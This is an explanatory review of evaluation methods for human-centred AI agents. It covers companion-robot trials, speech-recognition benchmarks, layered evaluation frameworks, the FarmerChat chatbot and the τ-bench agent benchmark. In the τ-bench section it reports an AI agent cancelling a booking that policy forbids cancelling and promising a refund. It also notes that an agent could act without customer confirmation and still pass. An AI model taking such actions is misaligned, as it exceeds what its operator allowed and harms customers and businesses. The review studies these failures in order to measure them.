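# Evaluating human-centred AI agents across technical, interaction and societal layers

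## The three layers and the terms needed to read the evidence

Human-centred AI agents are AI systems that talk with people, help them with tasks or share a space with them, and that designers and evaluators judge by what they do for those people. They include chatbots, tutors, coding agents, care robots and driverless taxis. Researchers evaluate them at three layers. The technical layer is the agent's own behaviour, tested without real users. The interaction layer is what people do, achieve, believe or feel when they use the agent. The societal layer is what happens to groups, institutions, markets or public safety once the agent is widely used.

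A companion robot for an older person living alone raises questions at all three layers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial of BOCCO emo, a small talking robot from the Japanese company Yukai Engineering, with people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo and felt lonely. Each had the robot at home for four weeks. It offered quizzes and small tasks morning and evening, reminded people about medicines and appointments, and read aloud messages that relatives typed on a phone. A daughter thinking of getting one for her mother would want to know whether it understands what her mother says and does the right thing, and whether her mother is better off with it. A government that pays for thousands of robots has to ask how families and care services will behave once the robots are there. Some US states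 already subsidise such devices through public health programmes, according to *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026).

### Passing at one layer and failing at the next

A reminder can go off on schedule and still not help. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 20-week study in which smart speakers reminded people with mild cognitive impairment (a loss of memory or thinking ability short of dementia) to take their medicine. People answered the reminders with questions such as "Are you sure I have not taken it", which the speaker could not answer. So they repeated themselves, rephrased, or explained how they used their pill organiser. About 38% of all user interactions came from misunderstandings like these. The speakers predate large language models, the technology behind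 current chatbots. A newer device would probably handle the question better, but it would still need a way to detect whether the pill had left the box.

People can also like a robot that does little for their state of mind. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five women aged 85 to 90 who lived with a small robot, RoBoHoN. They found it easy to use and were very satisfied with it, but their scores on standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. At that age, holding steady for 18 months might itself be a benefit, but a study of five people with no comparison group can't establish that. Meng (2026), in *Beyond Usability*, ran an eight-week home trial with 40 autistic children, some of whom kept a social robot while others had to give it up. Usability scores were exceptionally high. In interviews, though, guardians described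 some children who looked for human company after the robot was gone, and some whose social behaviour was limited to the robot while they had it.

Extending conclusions about individuals to society can also be misleading. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* reports that a method using data from Hyodol, a Korean care robot, identified most of the older people at risk of depression but also raised many false alarms. For one user, a false alarm may mean a single unnecessary phone call. As an invented example, suppose a town has 1,000 users, 100 of them at risk, and the tool flags 90 of those 100 along with 300 of the other 900. The care centre would then have to contact 390 people, 300 of whom are not at risk.

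### Agents, bodies and the people around them

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A workable definition for evaluation is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by talking, using software or moving in the world. An embodied agent has a physical body, as a care robot does. If the robot's conversation software ran on the mother's phone, it would be a virtual agent, which exists only on a screen, in a headset or as a voice.

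By this definition, BOCCO emo was only partly an agent during the trial. Trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote its replies to what people said, and the robot spoke them. The trial therefore tested how a responsive companion in the room affects a lonely person, but left open whether software could sustain the conversation without operators. Murayama and Takase expect the result to carry over to other robots, because participants described experiences similar to those in studies of fully automated robots. They also report that participants found the conversation authentic because humans were behind it, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect from software.

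"Human-centred" means that designers and evaluators judge a system by what it does for its users and the other people it affects. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026) call the second group indirect stakeholders, who include families and caregivers. In the design documents for one companion robot, Berlinger et al. (*Building a companion*, 2026) found that "human-centred" meant supporting the user's own goals and relationships and preventing overdependence on the robot. A robot that an older woman talks to all day could do badly by that standard even if she enjoys it.

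### What a benchmark measures

Researchers often test the technical layer with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For a companion robot the tasks could be voice commands from older speakers. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, took recordings of 83 older adults who had each read the same commands to Amazon's Alexa, and ran 29 of the commands through two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper. They scored each transcript by its word error rate:

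WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong word, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the software's error rate was about 0.14 higher for speakers with dementia than for cognitively normal speakers, or about 14 more errors per hundred words. The rate was no higher for speakers with mild cognitive impairment than for the normal group. The larger version of Whisper made fewer errors and narrowed the gap.

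Whether this tests "understanding the user" depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Suppose someone says "turn on the bedroom light". A transcript that omits "the" and one that has "bathroom" for "bedroom" both have an error rate of one in five, but the right light comes on only in the first case. Measures at the interaction layer have the same weakness. Zubatiy and colleagues at first treated a high number of interactions as a sign of success, but then noticed that some of the busiest users were unhappy and kept repeating a command that had failed.

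External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, times or versions of the system. The speakers in the Alexa recordings read from a script over a video call. Cohn and colleagues left out people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the sentences aloud, and cut remarks that strayed from the task. The results may not hold for a lonely person chatting to a robot at home, since most of that talk is off task.

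### Reading a trial

Murayama and Takase ran a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the agent, to find out whether users are better off. A computer assigned 36 people to have the robot BOCCO emo straight away and 37 to a control group, which went without it during the trial but could have it afterwards. Both groups filled in a 20-question loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80. Among the 68 people who finished, the average score fell by 3.7 points in the robot group, from 41.2 to 37.4 (the figures are rounded), and by 0.6 points in the control group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of 3.1 points.

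The control group matters because loneliness can ease without any robot. People who join a study when they are lonelier than usual tend to move back towards their usual level, an effect called regression to the mean. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, later pooled data from everyone who had used the robot, including the waiting group. Changes in individual loneliness scores ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13. Those who were loneliest at the start improved most, but regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, and Murayama and Takase do not attribute it to the robot.

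According to *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026), New York State reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among older people who had used another companion robot, ElliQ, for at least 30 days. That figure excludes anyone who stopped sooner. The people who stayed may have been healthier or more outgoing to begin with, and either trait could explain both why they kept using the robot and why they felt less lonely. This is confounding, a misleading association that arises because a third factor influences both use of the agent and the outcome. Random assignment guards against it because chance, rather than health or temperament, determines who gets the robot.

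The Tokyo participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some of the measured effect may reflect their hope of improving. The control group received no service, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of sympathetic operators who would answer at three in the morning.

The 3.1-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.9, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which an earlier trial of the robotic seal Paro had found and which they considered meaningful. The whole interval lies above zero and below 7, so the robot group improved more than the control group, but by less than they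 had hoped.

Intervals are just as useful for reading a result of "no effect". Contact with friends and relatives hardly changed in either group. The estimated difference was 0.1 contacts a month, but its interval runs from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more, on a base of about 37. The robot could have displaced a fifth of someone's human contact, and this trial might well have missed it. Pooling trials does not always narrow the interval. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants and expressed the effects in standard deviations. Depression fell by 0.25 (interval 0.02 to 0.48). The estimated fall in loneliness was larger, at 0.67, but its interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. Only three of the trials had measured loneliness, and their results differed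 widely.

The Tokyo result also has limited external validity. The participants had an average age of 82, 94% of them were women, and all had responded to an invitation to talk with a robot. The study does not show how BOCCO emo would affect a 70-year-old man who wants nothing to do with robots.

### Units, time scales and data

| | Technical layer | Interaction layer | Societal layer |
|---|---|---|---|
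| Question about a companion robot | Does it transcribe a request and act on it correctly? | Is the user less lonely? | Do families and care services change what they do? |
| Unit of analysis | One output | One person, or a person and a carer | A care home, a region, a population |
| Usual time scale | Minutes | Weeks or months | Years |
| Who tends to hold the data | Developers and public archives | Research teams and the companies that run the service | Governments, insurers and care providers |

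The unit of analysis is the thing that a study counts and compares, and it is easy to get wrong. Cohn and colleagues had up to about 2,400 recordings, but these came from only 83 people, and one person's recordings resemble each other. Their statistical model accounts for this resemblance, without which the results would have looked far more certain than they were. In their earlier studies, Zubatiy and colleagues treated the person with cognitive impairment and the care partner as one unit. Frequent use of the speaker by the care partner therefore counted as success for the person with cognitive impairment, who might never have spoken to it.

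At the societal layer the unit is larger still. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, compared Japanese nursing homes over time and found that robot adoption was associated with higher employment, better staff retention and fewer pressure ulcers. These robots monitored, lifted or moved residents, so they were very different from talking companions, but the study is an example of evidence at this layer. Average results can hide differences between types of robot. A Cato Institute brief on the same research adds that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. Confounding is again a concern, now on a larger scale, because a well-run home may both buy robots and keep its staff.

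The layers need different time scales because they measure different outcomes. Software can score a transcript in seconds, but a family may take a year to fall out of the habit of visiting on Sundays, so a four-week trial is unlikely to detect the change. Slower studies also cost more. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) describes a trade-off between an evaluation's realism and its practical cost, with field studies in natural settings at the realistic and expensive end. Slow studies are a particular problem for agents because the version people used in the first year may be off the market by the time its effects on care services can be measured.

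Access to the data varies from study to study. Anyone checking the speech result can use the same recordings, which are held in a research archive called DementiaBank. Outsiders cannot use the conversations from the BOCCO emo trial, and for privacy reasons Murayama and Takase did not analyse them either. Sometimes the maker holds most of the evidence. The researcher Broadbent told The Robot Report that the company behind ElliQ had mainly run one study of the robot itself, together with 15 government organisations. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that Hyodol sends its monitoring data to guardians and local welfare centres. A welfare centre could in principle link those data to its own records of visits and referrals, which a university team would struggle to obtain.

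### The USUS framework

The idea that one evaluation should cover both ease of use and social consequences is older than current AI. Liao and Xiao cite a history of 70 years of computer evaluation in which the main concern moved from whether the machine ran without failure, through its speed and its users' performance, to usability and finally to the user's whole experience. Human-robot interaction research went a step further in 2009, when Weiss, Bernhaupt and colleagues (2009), in *The USUS Evaluation Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, added societal impact. They had humanoid robots that work alongside people in mind. The name comes from the four factors in the framework, each of which breaks down into indicators:

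- Usability covers effectiveness, efficiency, learnability, flexibility, robustness and utility. Can the mother get the robot to set a reminder, and can she still do it next week?
- Social acceptance covers what people expect from the robot and how much effort they expect it to take, their attitude to technology and confidence in using it, and whether they form a group with the robot, grow attached to it and feel that it gives something back.
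- User experience covers emotion, the feeling of security, the robot's embodiment, its ability to perceive people, and experiences that people share around it.
- Societal impact covers quality of life, working conditions and employment, education, and cultural context.

Weiss and colleagues paired the indicators with methods from several disciplines: expert evaluation, user studies, questionnaires, physiological measures, focus groups and interviews. All of these gather evidence from individuals or small groups. Care workers in a focus group can describe their fears about their jobs, for example, but only employment records can show whether jobs were lost. USUS therefore included the societal layer in its evaluation but relied on interaction-layer methods to study it. Later frameworks for language models, such as the three-layer framework that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023, treat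 it as a separate level of evaluation. USUS also had no formula for weighing one factor against another, although the earlier PARADISE model had provided one for spoken dialogue systems.

Iglesias, García and colleagues, in *Extending the Evaluation of Social Assistive Robots with Accessibility Indicators*, found a different gap. A robot can do well on all four factors and still exclude an older person who cannot hear it or who needs longer to answer. They added accessibility as a fifth factor, renamed the framework AUSUS, and tried it on CLARC, a robot that carries out geriatric assessments, in a hospital and a retirement home. Their indicators include whether the robot's speech has captions, whether users can adjust the time they have to respond, and whether they can reach a person when they need one.

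## Published frameworks for layering an evaluation

Fourteen years after USUS, researchers at Google DeepMind gave societal impact its own layer and methods. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) addresses harm from systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Its approach comes from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to test each component for ways it could fail and treat those tests together as a full safety evaluation. Such tests are not enough where software and people interact freely, because the danger can come from how they combine.

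Their three layers, capability, human interaction and systemic impact, closely match the technical, interaction and societal layers. The capability layer also covers training data and filters, and the systemic impact layer covers settings from a single hospital to the natural environment. The boundaries between layers are gradual, so one test can produce results for two of them. For example, someone who tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions learns what the chatbot will produce, which is a capability result, and how hard it would be for a malicious user to get those instructions, which is an interaction result.

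### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their example. At the capability layer, evaluators can compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or count how many of them a reliable source supports. But a false output, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, may not mislead anyone, so evaluators also need to measure how credible outputs are. Automated realism scores for images agree poorly with human perception, so construct validity is a problem here too.

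Evaluation at the interaction layer covers whether anyone is deceived. Experimenters can ask people to tell synthetic items from real ones, or measure their beliefs before and after they talk to a system. These experiments can also reveal side effects of a safeguard that testing the software alone would miss. For example, labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled items, which is known as the implied truth effect.

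At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or estimate how much false synthetic content is in circulation. One group compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. Researchers can forecast such effects before a system is released, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that measuring them has to wait until the system is in wide use.

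The example is a catalogue of methods that different teams applied to different systems, not an evaluation of one model at all three layers. The claim that integrating the layers gives a comprehensive safety evaluation is therefore conceptual, although the US standards agency NIST has since tested the same applications at several levels in its ARIA pilot.

### Where evaluations cluster

The DeepMind group also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that its co-authors and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer. Three quarters targeted text output. Four covered audio and none covered video, even though Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that people believe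 synthetic misinformation more readily in video than in text.

Those figures are now historical. The selection rule also probably lowered the two smaller shares, because it excluded any evaluation that no one had yet applied to generative AI, including some established methods for studying trust or labour markets.

The most thorough recent survey examines a question related to layering, which is how fully evaluations of AI's social impacts are reported. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scores each on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap probably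 comes from how the sources were gathered, since developers scored zero on any topic they left out, whereas outside studies were found by searching for work on those topics. The scores also measure only how much detail was reported, not the quality of the evaluations.

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and that reporting on bias also declined. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. In one of ten interviews, a developer's representative said that such evaluations are often run only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

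Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of effects on people and society because these depend on how a model is deployed, so their results can't show whether more evaluations cover the interaction and societal layers now than in 2023. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives a more direct figure for agents, citing a systematic review in which only 15% of studies considered technical and human dimensions together. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) calls this pattern "measurement imbalance", meaning a bias towards technical metrics that are easy to quantify.

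Criticism of evaluations continued in 2026. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a deployed system is safe. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with similar capability scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes for users. None of these publications sorts evaluations into the DeepMind layers, so they give no newer figure to compare with 85.6%, but they make it likely that the imbalance has persisted.

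### The four-level playbook

A second framework, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), comes from people who fund and run aid projects. Thirty experts in computer science, economics and related fields contributed to it. It is meant for tools such as maths tutors and health chatbots in low- and middle-income countries. The playbook has four levels, each with a "minimum viable evaluation", the least that an organisation should do.

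| Level | Question | Who leads | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | AI engineers | Expert review of answers to 30 to 50 typical inputs, with pass marks and at least one safety measure |
| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Product managers | Automatic records of first and repeated use, conversations with users, and an A/B test |
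| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | User researchers and behavioural scientists | One behavioural measure, a short self-report, an early warning of harm, and a check against real outcomes |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as learning, health or income? | Economists and social scientists, ideally independent | A comparison group, a large enough sample, control over product versions, and cost data |

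In an A/B test, chance decides which of two versions each user gets, and the developers compare the results.

Level 1 belongs to the technical layer and levels 2 and 3 to the interaction layer. Level 4 mostly falls outside the societal layer, because a trial that compares the incomes of farmers with and without an app is still a study of individual users. If a million farmers took the same advice, planted the same crop and drove down its price, a trial in a few hundred villages would miss the fall. Weidinger and colleagues warn that wide adoption can cancel gains seen in a small experiment. Effects that spread beyond the users appear in the playbook mainly as a threat to the control group.

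### FarmerChat at four levels

The playbook's publishers have tried the levels on FarmerChat, a chatbot that gives farming advice by text, voice and image. The non-profit Digital Green runs the chatbot for about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* describes the results so far; one of its two authors is Digital Green's chief executive.

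At level 1, further training on chosen examples raised the model's average recall on a crop-advice benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5, though progress was uneven across crops. Recall is the share of the correct material that a model retrieves, so the newer version may still miss nearly half. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong additions, so an answer with all the right advice and a dangerous dose of pesticide would get a perfect recall score.

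At level 2, sign-up completion rose by 21% when Digital Green removed a lengthy registration process. Queries were 31% higher in a partnership with a phone company that waived data charges. Users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, though the Center for Global Development acknowledges that long sessions could also be a sign of confusion.

The level 3 evidence is that around seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya reported acting on the advice. That figure appears to come from 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), for which interviewers phoned 450 people drawn at random from Digital Green's user database. In that survey, 70% said they had applied advice in the past 30 days.

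60 Decibels then ran a more demanding test, in which interviewers phoned farmers, reminded them of a question they had recently asked FarmerChat, and asked what they had done as a result. Neither the interviewer nor the farmer could see the chatbot's reply during the call. Analysts later compared the farmer's account with that reply. For example, they recorded no match if FarmerChat had recommended breeding black soldier flies and the farmer had bought pesticide. On this test, 49% of all the farmers interviewed had done something that at least partly matched the advice, and roughly a quarter had done something that matched it completely.

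Even the stricter figure relies on what farmers said they did, and some of them might have bought the same fertiliser anyway. The composite measure in the same survey has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't include anything farmers did on the farm. 60 Decibels classed 61% of farmers as "meaningful users" based on their willingness to recommend the app, how far it met their needs and whether they felt it had improved their season.

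The respondents were also an unusual group of smallholders, since 51% had been to university or polytechnic and 72% were men. Most of them (80%) named text search as a useful feature, and only 19% named voice. But Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that voice was particularly important to less-educated farmers in early user testing in India and Kenya. A survey of current users is therefore weak evidence of what people who don't yet use the product would find useful.

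Level 4 evaluation is under way in two countries. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with about 3,000 observations planned. The trial randomises whole villages because farmers share advice with their neighbours. Half the villages get help installing and using FarmerChat, and half of each group also see a motivational video. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice services, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make decisions. Income is a secondary outcome. The trial runs until March 2027.

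In April 2026 the researchers amended the trial's design, according to the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public list of trials. They added wider sign-up sessions in 100 of the FarmerChat villages and feedback sessions in another 100, and left the remaining 100 unchanged. Once those sessions begin, only the unchanged villages will provide a clean estimate of the original programme's effect.

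The Ethiopian trial is listed in the same registry under the title *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). It covers 317 villages and about 2,600 farming households, and ends in January 2028. Its researchers calculated that they have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 21% in farm revenue. The trial would probably miss a 10% rise, which would matter a great deal to a poor household.

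Neither trial has published results. FarmerChat's effect on harvests and incomes is unknown.

### Does the order matter?

Weidinger and colleagues say their three layers have no order of importance or time, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. The playbook's levels build on each other. Abrol, Chia and colleagues set out the original version of these four levels in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, where they advise funders to match the evaluation to the product's stage of development and not to demand impact trials too early.

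The main argument for evaluating the levels in order is that it saves money. One example from Abrol and colleagues is a medical helpline for pregnant women. If it can't tell an emergency from an ordinary symptom, a test with a few dozen questions will reveal the fault within days. A trial of maternal health would take years and cost far more, and a disappointing result might not show what had gone wrong. Likewise, an app that people abandon after one session is unlikely to change anyone's income. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* is slightly less strict about the order, describing the levels as iterative but with a natural progression.

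Evaluating the layers in order can delay the discovery of harm. To benefit from FarmerChat, a farmer has to receive good advice, keep using the app and act on its recommendations, so a failure at any step is a good reason to postpone the trial. But a single bad answer can cause harm if one person follows it, so low retention is no reason to delay looking for harm. Weidinger and colleagues note that evidence from wide use comes too late to guide development, so evaluators can't always wait for it. They suggest using forecasts and small experiments in the meantime.

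The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests, since the DeepMind framework is about risk and the playbook is mostly about benefit, with safety checks from level 1 onwards. They still differ on products that are already spreading. The levels regulate when a funder pays for a trial, but they don't stop the product from growing in the meantime, and FarmerChat reached about 1.6 million farmers before either trial had reported. By contrast, Abrol and colleagues report that the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo ran a randomised pilot of Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on essays, found higher scores on national writing tests, and only then expanded the platform statewide.

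Another difficulty with a strict sequence is that the early levels rely on surrogate measures, which are quick or cheap stand-ins for the outcome that matters. Nobody can know whether repeat use of FarmerChat predicts income until a trial has measured both. The Center for Global Development accepts that no single lower-level metric reliably predicts the outcome and suggests combining several into an index, but a trial would also need to test whether the index predicts it.

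IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* therefore proposes a cycle. Developers first make sure that the model and product work and that users are beginning to change. Once the product is stable, they run one impact trial and use it to find out which quick measures track the final outcome. They can then A/B test each update on those measures. When the users, the product or the alternatives have changed enough, they run a new trial. IDinsight admits that adding up the gains from successive updates requires strong assumptions, which become less reliable as more time passes since the original trial.

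This looks like the most workable of the three positions for a product that changes every few months, though there is little evidence for any of them. Letrus and FarmerChat are single cases. A proper test would compare many projects that delayed their trials with many that did not, and look at how much each group learned for what it spent.

### Process evaluation

The four levels focus on the user. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues that this leaves out everyone else the tool depends on, and that a good product can fail in a trial for reasons that levels 1 to 3 would never detect. The remedy is a process evaluation, in which researchers set out what each person and organisation must do for the tool to work, then compare this with what they do in practice.

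One of its examples is a tool that helps midwives in rural clinics identify high-risk pregnancies. The model may classify risk well, and the midwife may use it exactly as intended and refer more women to hospital, but survival will not improve if the women have no transport or the hospital has no beds. The midwife is the user, but the tool is supposed to benefit the patient. IDinsight also describes teachers who put less effort into a topic because they believe a tutoring app has taken it over, which the students' usage data would not show.

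IDinsight supports the argument with the history of oral rehydration, a cheap mixture of salt, sugar and water for treating diarrhoea. The mixture worked, but uptake was slow because clinicians preferred drips and distribution was weak. It succeeded after health programmes trained mothers and community workers to prepare it themselves. This history is good evidence that delivery can decide whether an effective treatment helps anyone, but it is only an analogy for AI tools. The midwife and teacher examples are hypothetical.

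The Center for Global Development now lists process evaluation among the methods that organisations can repeat at every level. This meets part of the objection, but IDinsight also wanted satisfactory delivery to be an explicit condition for starting an impact trial. Process evaluation has no level of its own in the playbook and is not part of any minimum evaluation. In the DeepMind framework, the midwife's problem would fall under systemic impact, which includes small systems such as a clinic and its provision of care, and researchers could study it at any time.

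The Ethiopian trial directly tests part of the delivery chain. In one group of villages, the advisers who work with farmers receive training on FarmerChat. In another, advisers receive the same training and are also encouraged to sign farmers up. Comparing these groups should show whether training alone is enough.

### Newer proposals

Ziems and colleagues divide evaluation into model, human and societal levels in their May 2026 survey of human-centred language models. These levels resemble those in the DeepMind framework, but some tests fall at different levels. Ziems and colleagues put tests of bias and safety at the human level, whereas the DeepMind framework puts a test of whether a model reproduces stereotypes at the capability level, because no user takes part. Repeating the 2023 count with the newer scheme could therefore show a shift towards human evaluation even if there were no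 new studies of users.

More usefully, Ziems and colleagues broaden who counts as affected. Besides users and indirect stakeholders, they include the data workers who label examples and screen disturbing material, and the people whose writing went into the training data, often without their knowledge. An evaluator who starts at the finished product will overlook both groups. Reuel and colleagues found that only 8% of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The proposal that developers should involve affected people at every stage is a design philosophy, and the three-level division is a way of organising the literature, but neither is a tested method for evaluating a system better.

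*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that follow one person over months or years, such as health companions. The name combines "companion" and "body". The paper begins with an older adult who has missed a dose of medicine. A phone can repeat the reminder and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided to refuse.

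Their evaluation matrix adds a time dimension to the layers. The rows cover the agent's perception and memory, its predictions about the person, its interventions, and the outcome for the person. The columns run from a single interaction, through an episode such as pursuing one goal, to long-term use. For the person's outcome, the evaluator would look at understanding and meaningful choice in one interaction, capability and wellbeing over an episode, and dependence or loss of skill in the long run. An agent can do well in the early columns but badly in the last, for instance if it explains its decisions so smoothly that the user stops making their own. The matrix adds detail to the technical and interaction layers but barely covers the societal one, because it has no row for markets or institutions.

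Ding and colleagues also propose measures of agency, which they define as a person's capacity to understand, choose, refuse and correct. Some would be easy to apply to a companion robot. For example, when a user tells the robot that it has remembered something wrongly, evaluators could record how long the correction takes and whether the robot's later behaviour changes. To find out whether an agent has strengthened or weakened someone's abilities, evaluators would have to test the person without it after a period of use, ideally alongside people who never had it, because satisfaction ratings would not be enough.

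Ding and colleagues want evaluators to report these measures separately, and some severe failures, such as irreversible action without consent, would count against an agent however good its average. Their approach is still a proposal. They outline a benchmark called CombodiedBench, with modules for memory, escalation to a human and respect for relationships, but present no scores from it. They also haven't shown that their agency measures agree with one another, or that a low score predicts that a person will later cope less well alone.

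## Benchmarks and simulators that test the agent without people

Evaluators can test a chatbot with a list of questions and an answer key. An agent takes actions, so they also need an environment where it can act. They build a small artificial one, such as a shop's order database or a simulated kitchen, give the agent a task, and check whether it leaves the environment in the right state. Because the environment is artificial, the agent's mistakes don't harm real customers or damage real property.

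### A τ-bench task from start to finish

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a widely used test of virtual agents from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service AI. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set it in two imaginary businesses. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. Each task runs in the same way:

1. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one shop task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.
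2. The agent receives the shop's policy and 15 software tools. Seven of them change the database, for example by cancelling an order. The others look things up, do sums or transfer the customer to a human.
3. The agent and the customer exchange messages, and the agent can use tools between replies. In the original version it can take at most 30 actions, counting both replies and tool calls. The conversation ends when the customer signals that she has finished.
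4. Software compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for anything the customer needed to know. For Mei Davis, the return of the water bottle must be the only change, and the messages must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.
5. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 if either fails.

The test gives no partial credit. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which reports results on the second version of the test, describes a run in which GPT-4o mini correctly moved a customer from business class to economy on all five of his bookings. It scored 0 because it then told him he had saved $14,965, when he had actually saved $23,553.

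Checking the end state lets the agent word its replies and order its steps as it likes. This check works only if every task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that turned out to be ambiguous. The check doesn't cover how the agent reached the end state, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still score 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

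In 2024 the best of 12 models, GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In November 2026 the highest score in OpenRouter's airline results was 80%, by GPT-5.1. Current models can probably do better, because OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models run by many hosting companies, uses the test to compare the hosts, not to rank the newest models. Better agents do not account for the whole rise from 35% to 80%, because a different language model now plays the customer, and OpenRouter warns that changing this model shifts the scores.

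### Average success and reliability

One of the airline tasks is a request to cancel a booking that the policy says cannot be cancelled. In one of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o mini correctly refused. In another, it cancelled the booking and promised a refund of $208. An average over many runs would hide this inconsistency, and an airline that handles the same request thousands of times needs to know about it.

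Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent has the same probability p of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, of 0.8^8, or about 17%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the same agent's pass@8 is above 99.99%. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate eight programs, test them all and keep one that works. It doesn't suit tasks like issuing airline refunds, where each attempt takes effect immediately.

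In practice, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and evaluators average this share over the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs, both runs succeeded in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 62%.

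The 17% figure assumes that the agent has an 80% chance of solving every task. If it instead always solved 80 tasks out of 100 and always failed the other 20, its average and its pass^8 would both be 80%. Real agents fall somewhere between. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%, which means that the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Consistent failures are easier for a company to handle than random ones, because it can send the requests that the agent always gets wrong to its staff.

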